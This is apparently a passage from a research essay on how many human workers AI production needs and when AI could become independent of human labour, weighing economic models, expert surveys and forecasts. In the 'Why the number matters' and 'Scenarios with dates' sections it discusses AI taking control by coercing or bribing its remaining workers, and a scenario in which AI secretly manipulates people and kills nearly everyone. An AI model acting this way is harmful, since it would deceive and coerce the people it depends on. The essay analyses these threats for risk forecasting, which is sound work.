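Soldiers would have more immediate power than workers, but they might not keep it for long. An industry that no longer needed people could soon build enough drones to replace many soldiers, as well as the robots to maintain those drones. The period in which people ran the army but not the economy would then last only as long as governments, or whoever controlled the factories, chose to keep human soldiers.

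The period in which armies no longer needed most of their soldiers but industry still needed workers could last much longer, because it would end only when machines could do the hardest jobs in mining, chip-making and repair. Workers might keep their leverage during that period for decades if Lee is right about robots and unwritten knowledge, or for only a few years if Cotra is right.

The two transitions would probably overlap. Armies could automate most targeting and planning while people still supplied and repaired the weapons, and would lose their last mechanics at about the same time as industry did. Before then, there would be fewer and fewer people who could refuse an order. In the drone unit example, 950 of the 1,250 people had already gone, and most of the remaining 300 were technicians who might never learn what the drones had been sent to do.

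## How many people would the last unautomated tasks need?

Most of the people left in the drone unit were technicians doing small repairs that changed from day to day. Every industry that AI depends on has work like this. The last human workers might therefore be spread thinly across all of those industries, rather than concentrated in one that is automated last, such as chip-making.

In his debate with Cotra, Lee expects firms to use specialised machines for 95% to 99% of a job, hire a person to do the rest, and then expand the whole arrangement. A self-driving lorry would still need someone to unload it, and a phone company would still need people to crawl under buildings to connect fibres. Each task might take only minutes, but the tasks are scattered across places such as telephone poles and Chilean mines, so a spare worker in Taiwan couldn't help when a mine's machinery jams.

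Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of these remaining tasks together, much as AI did with mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, using methods specific to each. AI then became able to code, converse and write essays at around the same time, because companies had trained models on a very broad range of examples. If physical work follows the same pattern, nobody will have to design a machine specifically to work in crawl spaces.

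Lee accepts that this would change things, so he watches humanoids in particular. If robotics advanced quickly but firms bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. If humanoids began to fill a growing share of jobs, he could imagine the automated share reaching 100% after a decade or so.

### One task in twenty

Binder thinks a few hard-to-automate tasks would limit growth less than one might expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. He expects engineers to have automated the final tasks by then.

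Suppose people do all the work at first, and machines then take over all but a fraction *f* of it. Each unit of output now needs only *f* times as much human labour, so the same workforce can support 1/*f* times as much output. That is 20 times as much if *f* is 5%, and 100 times if *f* is 1%. The fraction has to be a share of working hours, not a share of task types, because one type of task in 20 might occupy a quarter of the workforce.

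The rule also assumes that everyone who loses a job can do the remaining work. If only a fraction *q* of them can, output can grow by a factor of (*f* + *q*(1 − *f*))/*f*.

| Work left to people | All displaced workers can do it | Half can | A tenth can | None can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 3 times | 1.4 times | No growth |
| 5% | 20 times | 10.5 times | 2.9 times | No growth |
| 1% | 100 times | 50.5 times | 10.9 times | No growth |

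If the economy doubled every year, 20-fold growth would take a little over four years. If only a tenth of displaced workers could do the remaining jobs, the shortage would begin after about a year and a half. AI giving instructions through an earpiece would help people do jobs that need little practice. AI producers could also recruit workers from the rest of the economy, so AI production could grow further than the table suggests.

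Location is harder to fix. Suppose 20,000 mines, substations and factories each need a person for one hour a week. That is 20,000 hours of work a week, which 500 full-time employees could do if they could travel instantly. If the work can't wait for someone to travel, each site needs a person present all 168 hours of the week. That takes 4.2 full-time employees per site, or 84,000 in all, which is 168 times as many people for the same amount of work.

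Owners could reduce the number of people needed by running spare machines until a travelling crew arrived. If the robots on site were physically capable but poorly controlled, people could also steer them remotely, and one control room could serve many mines.

### Growth without independence

Binder's argument is a good answer to the claim that a few human tasks would stop growth, but it does not show that AI could do without people. If the remaining 5% of the work is essential, losing the people who do it stops everything else once stocks and spare parts run out. According to Planned Obsolescence, no major sector of the economy has yet reached adequacy, however much machinery it has.

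Growth in output would increase the number of people AI needed. If *W* people sustain AI today, machines take over all but a fraction *f* of their work, and output then grows by a factor of *g*, AI would need *W* × *f* × *g* people. The table sets *W* at 30 million for illustration.

| Work left to people | People needed at today's output | At 20 times today's output | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
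| 5% | 1.5 million | 30 million | 150 million |
| 1% | 300,000 | 6 million | 30 million |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 600,000 | 3 million |
| 0.01% | 3,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |

In Binder's case, once output has grown 20-fold, AI needs as many people as it did at the start. To reduce its dependence on people, an industry would have to automate faster than it grew, or stop growing.

The table treats every job that people still do as one that only people can do, but machines may be able to do many of the last jobs at a higher price. Suppose people do the last 1% of the work because a robot would cost ten times as much. Without those people, the industry's costs would rise by about 9%, but it would keep running. If no machine could do that 1% at any price, the industry would stop.

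*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes a similar distinction formally. It defines a task as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when people or machines do ever more of the task, or when each extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. People may keep a bottleneck task when computing power is limited because automating it would take a lot of computing, but with unlimited computing power they keep it only if no amount would be enough to automate it. Only tasks that machines cannot do with the resources they would actually have rule out self-sufficiency.

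Outsiders may find it hard to tell which kind of task is left. In her essay on self-sufficient AI, Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd jobs throughout AI production and nobody knows how replaceable they are.

### Weak links

Economists use weak-link models to describe production that depends on its scarcest task. In these models, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is zero, no substitution is possible, and output equals the amount of the scarcest task. At any value below one, output is zero if any task stops completely.

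Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a value of 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The table applies this value to an imaginary economy with ten equally important tasks, all done by people and each starting at 100 units a day.

| What happens | Output if nothing can substitute | Output at an elasticity of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Machines do nine tasks ten times as fast | 100 | 264 |
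| Machines do nine tasks without limit | 100 | 268 |
| The same, and all the workers move to the tenth task | 1,000 | 2,680 |
| Machines do nine tasks without limit, and the tenth stops | 0 | 0 |

Once machines do nine of the ten tasks ten times as fast, making them infinitely fast adds almost nothing. As Binder argues, moving the workers to the tenth task adds a great deal. But the last row of the table is zero in both columns, no matter how many workers had moved.

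Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI did all office work with infinite productivity. They estimate that this work accounts for about a third of the American economy, and that output would rise by less than a fifth. The increase looks small partly because the calculation leaves everything else unchanged, so former office workers don't take other jobs.

Their model of the future does let workers move. In one version, people keep 3% of tasks forever, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, about 0.5% a year. In another, machines take over every task and growth explodes. If automation continues at its historical pace, the two versions are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Growth figures from those decades would therefore be little help in judging whether AI was on course to do without people.

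Other writers think Jones and Tonetti expect too little growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because its author expects automation sooner. The last row of the table doesn't depend on which side is right about growth.

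Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI, because machines must take over the vast majority of tasks before growth accelerates. They also create danger, because damage to one link can do great harm. His example is a criminal who uses AI to attack the financial system. The same reasoning applies to an AI that lost its last repair crews.

Only some weak links affect whether AI can become independent of human labour, though. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and caring for a patient with dementia. An automated industry would need the electrician's skills but not the teacher's. Similarly, Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that machines could multiply rapidly even if people remained essential for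 making consumer goods. AI could therefore stop needing human labour even if people always have jobs.

### O-rings and chains

In a related model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the result. Economists call it the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Twenty tasks done at 99% quality give a result of 82%. If one of them falls to 50%, the result falls to 41%. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, traces the model to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer and gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

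Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers who lose some tasks to machines can spend more time on the others. Suppose a technician does four tasks at 90% quality each, which multiply to an overall quality of 66%. A machine then takes over three of them at 88%, and the technician, with a whole day for the fourth, does it at 99%. Overall quality rises to 67%, even though the machine is worse than the technician was at every task it took. If the machine took the fourth task as well, overall quality would fall to 60%. The firm would therefore want to automate three tasks and keep the technician, as in Lee's picture.

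Handing work back and forth also costs money, which can make it cheaper to remove the last person. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several in a row. Suppose AI can do four steps of a five-step job for $1 each but needs $4 for the middle one, which a person could do for $2. If each of the two handovers costs $1.50, the job costs $9 with the person and $8 with AI throughout, so the firm gives AI the middle step even though a person could do it for less. Demirer and colleagues find that existing automation fits this pattern, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

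Handovers could be especially expensive at remote sites. A mine that keeps one person underground has to provide ventilation, lighting and a way out, so a slow and clumsy robot might still be cheaper. This gives firms a reason to automate the last step even if machines do it badly, as long as they can do it at all.

Automation might also slow down as it nears completion. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model machines that learn tasks from data. Even when automation is eventually complete, the share of tasks done by people shrinks only as a power law. For instance, if the share were inversely proportional to time and stood at 10% after 10 years, it would take another 90 years to reach 1%, compared with 10 years if it fell tenfold every decade. Their model also produces explosive growth, so output could soar while a small and slowly shrinking group of people still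 did essential work.

### Tens of millions or thousands?

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, and Lee did not dispute this. They disagree about how far the number could fall while some people were still necessary. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do nearly all the physical work, with a few thousand people doing the rest. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, but does not know whether it would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

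With a starting workforce of 30 million, 99% automation would leave 300,000 people, and leaving only 3,000 would take 99.99%. Lee's range of 95% to 99% is therefore incompatible with Cotra's figure of thousands unless the industry becomes much smaller or simpler.

Industry might well become simpler, and Lee and Cotra disagree partly about what people would be sustaining. Lee has in mind a modern civilisation, with its many products and the many inputs each one needs. Cotra is asking about an AI population of reasonable size, which could do without most of those products. An AI that used simpler chips and ran on a few solar-powered sites would need fewer mines, fewer suppliers and fewer people to work at them. Lee's picture of scattered tasks is more convincing for an industry still serving human customers than for one reduced to what AI needs to keep running.

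Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 7 million digital workers on tasks that AI can already do. The estimate compares the amount of text OpenAI's models process with the amount a person gets through in a day. If Cotra's guess is right, today's AI needs more people to sustain it than one leading company's AI could replace. The total number of people needed could rise simply because there was more AI, so a useful measure would be the number needed per million digital workers.

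### Why the number matters

Cotra cares about the number of people needed because it affects whether AI systems could take control against most people's wishes. If they needed 30 million people, about one in every 270 people alive would have to cooperate. If they needed 3,000, only about one in 2.7 million would, and a few threats, bribes or willing defectors might be enough.

Bargaining power also depends on how many other people could do the work. If AI needed 300,000 people to carry boxes and clear jams, almost any adult could replace a striker, so these workers would have little power unless most of the population refused to help. If AI needed 3,000 turbine specialists and only 4,000 existed, a strike by half of them would leave it a third short. But a ruler or an AI could watch and threaten 4,000 specialists much more easily than a whole population.

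Economic models can make the last workers look very powerful. In the version of Jones and Tonetti's model in which some tasks always require people, the share of income going to machine owners eventually falls to zero, because machines are abundant and people are scarce. This assumes that people can change jobs and ask for more money, whereas people working under threat would not receive that income even though they would be just as essential.

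In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether needing people would lead AI to treat them well. In their model, families of AI systems compete to reproduce, and failures occasionally strike a whole family at once. People help the systems recover. If people favour systems that have helped them, helping people works like insurance, and competition can select for it even though it uses resources.

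Two things can undo this. Once AI systems can repair themselves well enough, they no longer benefit from helping people, even if people reward that help perfectly. People may also stop checking which systems deserve their help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. If workers repaired every broken machine regardless of what it had done, they would still be needed but would have no influence.

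Lo and Zhao find that if AI systems cannot recover without people, they can't drive the human population to zero, because the systems weaken as the population shrinks. This protection is limited, since an AI that needed 3,000 people would need to keep only 3,000 alive. The model is abstract and doesn't include mines or repair crews, so it can't be used to estimate the population at which human influence would disappear.

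### Counting the people

Cotra wants a map of the jobs people still do in AI production. It would also track, over time, how many people could die without affecting the AIs, but nobody appears to have made one. TSMC and ASML together employ about 135,000 people, which is less than half a percent of Cotra's guess of 30 million. If that guess is roughly right, nearly all the people in these jobs work for less well-known employers.

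The answer depends partly on how workers who serve both AI and other customers are counted. Suppose a mine with 1,000 employees sells 2% of its copper to companies that supply AI. Allocating its workers in proportion to sales gives 20 people, while counting everyone at a workplace that AI depends on gives 1,000. The smallest crew that could keep those customers supplied might be 150, because pumps and roads need upkeep however little copper the mine produces. This last figure comes closest to answering Cotra's question, but it is also the hardest to find because no company publishes it.

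A researcher could get the first figure quickly from input-output tables. They would trace everything that chip plants, data centres and power stations buy, including what their suppliers buy, and multiply the amount bought from each industry by that industry's number of workers per dollar of output. Finding the smallest crew would require visiting workplaces to ask how soon production would stop if particular workers left, whether a machine could do their jobs at a higher price, and how many other people could take over.

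*GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the closest thing to a count of the people needed. It models how many years of skilled-trade labour the United States will need for its AI infrastructure up to 2030. But it covers only one country and one kind of work, and it estimates the labour needed for expansion rather than the minimum number of workers who could keep the infrastructure running.

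Globaia's *AI Supply Chain* is an interactive map of the stages from energy and raw materials to AI services. It marks the stages where one company or region controls most of the world's supply, and lets readers trace a single material, such as sugar, to a finished chip. A surveyor could use it as a list of places to visit.

The Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025) uses interviews to describe a "human stack" of tens of thousands of scientists and engineers behind an AI chip, in fields from geology to subatomic physics. One firmware engineer could not think of a type of engineering that wasn't involved. Tens of thousands is far below Cotra's guess, but the article is about specialists, whereas many of the people in Lee's examples drive, lift, climb and repair things.

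## Would the milestones arrive together or decades apart?

Several forecasters have guessed when AI could stop needing people, though nobody has counted how many it needs now. Their dates range from 2030 to the 2070s and beyond, and some forecasters accept that it may never happen. Nearly all expect machines to master thinking before physical work, but they disagree much more about how long the physical work would take after that.

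### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that AI might become self-sufficient within five years and was more likely than not to do so within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI could probably carry on for centuries. In his debate with Cotra, Lee put the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

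The two may not disagree much about when AI will have the necessary mental abilities. Lee had posted on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if it had them within ten years, though he expected it to lack bodies. His median therefore implies a gap of about 40 years between AI having those abilities and AI no longer needing human labour.

Only 10 to 20 years of Lee's 50-year estimate are for manufacturing robots in large numbers. That would put the first fully capable prototype 30 to 40 years away, unless unwritten knowledge holds AI back for longer than robotics does. Most of Lee's gap is time for invention, so faster factories would not shorten it much.

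Cotra gives her order of events in Planned Obsolescence, where she applies adequacy, parity and supremacy to both AI research and AI production.

| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years, perhaps already | After supremacy in research |
| Parity | About two years later | Later, as AI and robots spread |
| Supremacy | Within a further year | Well after AI becomes self-sufficient |

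The research column adds up to about five years, or until roughly 2031. Cotra expects research parity to give AI companies the equivalent of millions of researchers, up from thousands now. The resulting AIs could learn new skills from far less data, including how to control robots, run mines and make chips. Adequacy in production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough robots for it to control.

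Cotra's ten-year forecast leaves about five years for that, which may be barely enough. At the growth rates in Denain and Rivière's scenario, once demand jumped, factories run by people would take about four to seven years to make enough robots to replace 30 million workers. Cotra's dates leave time to spare only if the rush to build robots starts before AI has taken over AI research, or if AI needs the work of far fewer than 30 million people. She does expect firms to automate physical work and software in parallel, which would start the rush early.

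### Scenarios with dates

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, has one of the shortest gaps anyone has proposed. In one of its two endings, superintelligent AI exists by about the end of 2027. It then directs a fast-growing robot industry and kills nearly everyone in 2030. Cotra notes that the AI in this scenario secretly gets people to provide some of the infrastructure it needs, so human labour helps close the gap.

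The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In a footnote quoted by a reader, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even though governments have agreed to severe limits on robot production. That is equivalent to doubling about every 16 months.

In *AI 2040*, an enormous economic expansion comes before superintelligence. The scenario illustrates that the order is partly a political choice. If governments slowed AI research more than they slowed factories, they would narrow the gap between superintelligence and the expansion, and could even make the expansion come first.

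Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman discussed the same gap in a 2025 podcast. One guessed that AI would do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person by 2034, and the other by 2035, with a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. They disagreed about how far physical work would lag behind. One thought it would lag because matching the output of billions of people takes billions of machines, which take time to build.

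The other was doubtful, because AI could help design cheaper robots, and a company earning hundreds of billions of dollars could pay to run a huge number of design experiments at once. The first replied that engineers improve a machine by building it, watching how operators use it and then revising the design. If most of what they need to learn appears only after months of use, extra experiments won't help much, and the gap will be long however clever the AI is.

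They also estimated that Americans spend only about 30% of their working time on tasks that could be done entirely remotely. One of them thought that automating those tasks over a decade might raise economic growth to 10% a year, but that 30% a year would require robots. A long period of growth around 10% would therefore be a sign that the automation of physical work was lagging.

### What AI researchers expect

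Expert surveys seem to offer the best evidence for a gap of many decades. AI Impacts has run a series of them since 2016, asking researchers about two milestones that VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* explains. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" exists when they could do the same for every occupation. The table gives the years by which researchers, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each.

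| When researchers answered | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2023 figures come from AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The last row comes from the edition of the survey AI Impacts published in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

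Taken literally, the two questions should not have such different answers. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not employers adopt them, so slow adoption can't explain the difference. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) calls the questions "conceptually similar" and says that the headline date is biased because it leaves out the answers about occupations.

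According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think definitions and wording may explain part of it. Perhaps respondents asked about tasks picture a series of tests that a machine could pass, while those asked about occupations picture a nurse or an electrician getting through a whole day. If so, the later dates are worth taking seriously, since keeping AI running takes many full days of work like that. But the gap would still measure how the question's framing affected the answers, rather than the time between two events.

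Summaries of the surveys can obscure this. AI Impacts asked about every task, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. That description makes the 69-year gap look like a forecast of how long the last few jobs would take.

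The gap is also much smaller at lower probabilities. In 2023, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 10% chance that they could do every occupation by 2037, only a decade later.

Forecast dates far in the future depend heavily on how analysts process the survey answers. Each researcher supplies a few pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

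Suppose a researcher gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 30% chance within 50, but doesn't give a median. An analyst who assumes the same chance every year and fits it to the second answer gets a median of 97 years, while one who draws a straight line through both answers gets 80.

The respondents are not ideal judges of physical industry, because they know about AI but not necessarily about mines or turbines. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

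The trend is more informative than any single gap, because the wording of the questions should distort each edition of the survey in a similar way. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions were nearly identical in the three editions up to 2023. Between 2022 and 2024, the date for tasks moved 18 years closer and the date for occupations moved 66 years closer. However researchers interpret the question about occupations, they now expect that milestone to follow the one for tasks much sooner.

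### What Davidson's takeoff model can date

Davidson's compute-centric model, which Open Philanthropy published, estimates only the length of takeoff, from when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can automate 100%.

The main quantity is effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = quality of software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

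Davidson guesses that training AI to do every cognitive task would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do a fifth of them. The plausible range is from 10 times to 100 million times. The takeoff lasts as long as developers take to increase effective compute by that much.

| Method | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, with no help from AI | 8 years |
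| More detailed model, with no help from AI | 12 years |
| The same model, with AI speeding up research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

Davidson's personal median is also 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

None of these figures is an estimate of when AI would become independent of human labour. Davidson's definition of cognitive work covers any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, including how a plumber interprets what he sees. Takeoff could therefore end with AI doing all of the plumber's thinking while people still mend the pipes. The model also ignores delays in putting AI to use.

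The model treats physical industry mostly as an assumption. Davidson assumes that machines and equipment do a fixed share of the work, which neither people nor AI can take over. Unlimited AI would raise output only about sixfold if nobody built more equipment, though Davidson calls this figure a wild guess. The model also assumes that world spending on AI computing starts out doubling about every three years, a guess based partly on how long fabs take to build. Using the model to predict the automation of fabs would therefore yield little more than this assumption.

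The model is still useful for one part of a longer calculation. Suppose AI can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks in 2028, takeoff lasts three years, and the robots and factories take another five. AI would become independent in 2036, as Cotra expects. If takeoff lasted 20 years instead and the physical part still took five, the date would be 2053.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | What comes first | What comes last | Gap | Conditions |
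|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2026 | AI research goes better without people, about 2031 | Self-sufficient AI, more likely than not by 2036 | About 5 years | Firms automate software and physical work in parallel |
| Lee, 2026 | AI is clever enough, possibly by 2036 | Self-sufficient AI, median about 2076 | About 40 years | Robots need much better bodies; may never happen |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superintelligence, about the end of 2027 | AI does without people, 2030 | 2 to 3 years | One ending of a scenario |
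| *AI 2040*, 2026 | Output grows 200-fold in the 2030s | Superintelligence, 2040 | Up to 10 years | Governments restrict AI and robots |
| Sevilla and Edelman, 2025 | AI does every cognitive task, 2034 or 2035 | Robots do physical work, no date | Disputed | Computing keeps expanding |
| AI Impacts survey, answered in 2024 | Machines could do every task, 2042 | Machines could do every occupation, 2098 | 56 years | The two definitions overlap |
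| Davidson, 2023 | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate 100% | 3 years | Leaves out bodies and delays in use |

Only Cotra and Lee forecast the same final event under the same definition, so their disagreement is the most informative in the table. But it doesn't settle the order of the physical steps, because neither gives separate dates for robotics, chip-making and energy.

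### Reasons to expect a cluster

The milestones could arrive together because they share an obstacle: fabs, power plants, mines and supply units still need people largely because machines can't do varied manual work. A robot able to learn any such job from a short demonstration could replace workers in all of them at once. This is why Cotra relies so heavily on general-purpose robots.

Faster AI research could also help every strand. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. It argues that AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and that years of progress might then take months or less, though it calls the evidence preliminary. If control is what holds robots back, anyone who expects AI research to be automated soon should also expect better robots soon.

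Cotra has another reason to expect short delays near the end. If the last necessary abilities take several more years to arrive, companies will have spent those years installing earlier systems throughout the AI industry. A mine that already used AI to plan its work and steer its lorries could adopt a better model much more quickly than one starting without AI.

### Reasons to expect decades between them

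Strands that rely on the same ability still need different equipment. A better robot controller can be sent to existing robots as a software update, but a large gas turbine now takes more than five years to arrive. One of the Epoch AI researchers suggests, as a rule of thumb, that each tenfold expansion of AI infrastructure takes a year longer than the last. Three expansions would take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 years, and four would take 10. Humanoid robots, which start from almost zero, need more of these expansions than electricity does.

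The hardware problems differ too. Engineers who improve robot fingertips learn little about casting turbine blades or printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Permission is another obstacle, and it comes from different authorities. One licenses reactor operators, and another decides whether a weapon may choose its own targets.

Success in one strand might even delay the others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that governments would become much more likely to regulate AI once computers could think and talk cheaply. They also expect human-level AI to raise the risk of war, because rival powers would fear for their security and their export markets. They write that if China invaded Taiwan, the sanctions alone could shut down most of the world's AI chip production. A breakthrough in thinking could then be followed by a long delay in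 chip-making.

Some setbacks would delay all the strands equally. If investors lost faith in AI, they would stop funding robots, fabs and power plants alike. The milestones might then arrive decades later than Cotra expects but still close together, so evidence that independence is far away does not necessarily show that its steps will be widely spaced.

### Four waiting times

The size of the effect is easiest to see in an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose robotics, chip-making, energy and armed force each need a breakthrough of their own, and each wait averages 10 years. Suppose also that the waits are independent and exponential, meaning that the chance of success is the same every year. For *n* waits that average *m* years each:

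average time to the first = *m*/*n*

average time to the last = *m* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*)

If four milestones each take 10 years on average, the first arrives after an average of 2.5 years and the last after nearly 21. Chance alone therefore separates them by more than 18 years on average, even though none is harder to reach than the others.

Now suppose one breakthrough, such as a general-purpose robot, starts all four strands, and each then takes 2 years on average. The average gap between the first and last to finish falls to under 4 years. In the table's last column, the same breakthrough happens, but one strand, perhaps chip-making, takes 15 years on average instead of 2.

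| | Four separate breakthroughs | One breakthrough | One breakthrough, one slow strand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to the first milestone | 2.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.6 years |
| Average time to the last | 20.8 years | 4.2 years | 15.5 years |
| Average gap | 18.3 years | 3.7 years | 14.9 years |
| Chance that all four fall within 5 years | 6% | 77% | 26% |

The times in the last two columns are counted from the breakthrough. A single slow strand restores most of the gap between milestones, so one convincing example is enough to support the view that they would arrive decades apart. Anyone who expects the milestones to arrive close together has to show that general-purpose robots and better AI would speed up every strand, including the hardest one.

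If the shared breakthrough took 10 years on average, the first milestone would come after about 10.5 years and the last after about 14. The first would arrive much later, and the last much sooner, than with four separate breakthroughs. Years without any milestone could therefore be followed by several in quick succession, while an early success in a single strand would be mild evidence that the strands are moving separately.

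"Milestone" here means that people leave a strand's own workplaces, because on the strict zero-people test the industrial strands would all pass together.

### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probability that, by 2043, AI deployed at scale will do most human work for less than $25 an hour. They assigned a probability to each of ten steps and multiplied the probabilities. The table groups their steps.

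| Steps | Probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level algorithms, fast learning, low running costs | 60%, 40%, 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap and good robots, enough chips and power | 60%, 46% | 28% |
| No derailment by regulation, caution prompted by AI, war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 38% |
| All ten | | 0.4% |

They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say the method can go wrong by ignoring alternative routes to the same result, or by estimating each step as if the earlier ones had not already happened. They believe they avoided both errors.

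The second mistake matters most for clustering. Suppose each of the four strands has a 50% chance of being automated by some date. If the strands are independent, the chance that all four are automated by then is about 6%. But suppose instead that there is an even chance that someone invents a general-purpose robot. Each strand has a 90% chance of being automated if that happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each strand still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all four is now 33%.

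Multiplication still works in the second case if each probability assumes that the earlier strands have succeeded. The first strand has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, a general-purpose robot probably exists, so the second has an 82% chance, the third 89% and the fourth 90%. If the strands share a cause, the probabilities should rise from one strand to the next.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance at 60% for robots but only 46% for chips and power. They already assume that companies would build fabs and power plants far faster than today. Their remaining doubt is about how many chips AI would need, since making 100,000 wafers would be easy and making a billion nearly impossible. But cheap robots should also make fabs and power plants easier to build, which is a reason to go above 46%.

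Even a large correction barely changes their overall estimate. Raising the 46% to 80% brings it to 0.7%, and treating both physical steps as certain brings it to only 1.4%. The total is low mainly because of the first row of the table. If AI became capable, quick to learn and cheap to run, their other estimates would give about a 10% chance by 2043.

The lowest estimate in that row, 16% for low running costs, matters less for independence than for the economy. An employer won't pay $100 an hour for a machine that replaces a $25-an-hour worker. An AI industry with no people left to hire could pay that much, as long as it could replace its equipment faster than it wore out. The 0.4% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that AI could do without people, though the same method would work with steps chosen for that question. Those steps would need to include alternative routes, such as simpler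 chips or biological machines, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders largely rule out by assuming transistors made in expensive fabs.

### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct test of clustering would be to give each new robot model the same set of jobs from different strands, such as changing a pump in a fab, replacing an inverter at a solar farm and clearing a jammed conveyor in a mine. If scores on all of them rose together, a single breakthrough could plausibly start every strand. If each job needed its own training data and hand design, each strand would probably have to wait for its own breakthrough. So far, robots transfer their skills poorly to new tasks, which suggests separate waits, but robot models are changing fast.

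Cotra asks whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is mostly cost, which tends to fall as production grows. If nobody could build one at any price, robotics needs an invention that may not help the other strands. She would like to see one graph of the quality of robot hands and another of how many humanoids factories make.

The years after AI reaches parity in AI research would be especially informative about the spacing of the later milestones. Cotra expects robot control to start improving noticeably faster, and mines, fabs and power plants to be automated after that. If software improved rapidly for five years while robots improved at their old pace, Lee's 40-year gap would look much more likely. Cotra says she would also expect slower progress if machines of any kind, humanoid or specialised, were not taking over more of the work in AI production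 within a few years.

Better surveys could help before then. A survey could ask for separate dates for robots, fabs, power plants and armies, instead of asking about all tasks or all occupations. It could then ask respondents to suppose that general-purpose robots arrived ten years earlier than they expected, and to give the other dates again. A respondent who expects the milestones to cluster would move the date for fabs earlier by nearly as much, say eight years rather than one.
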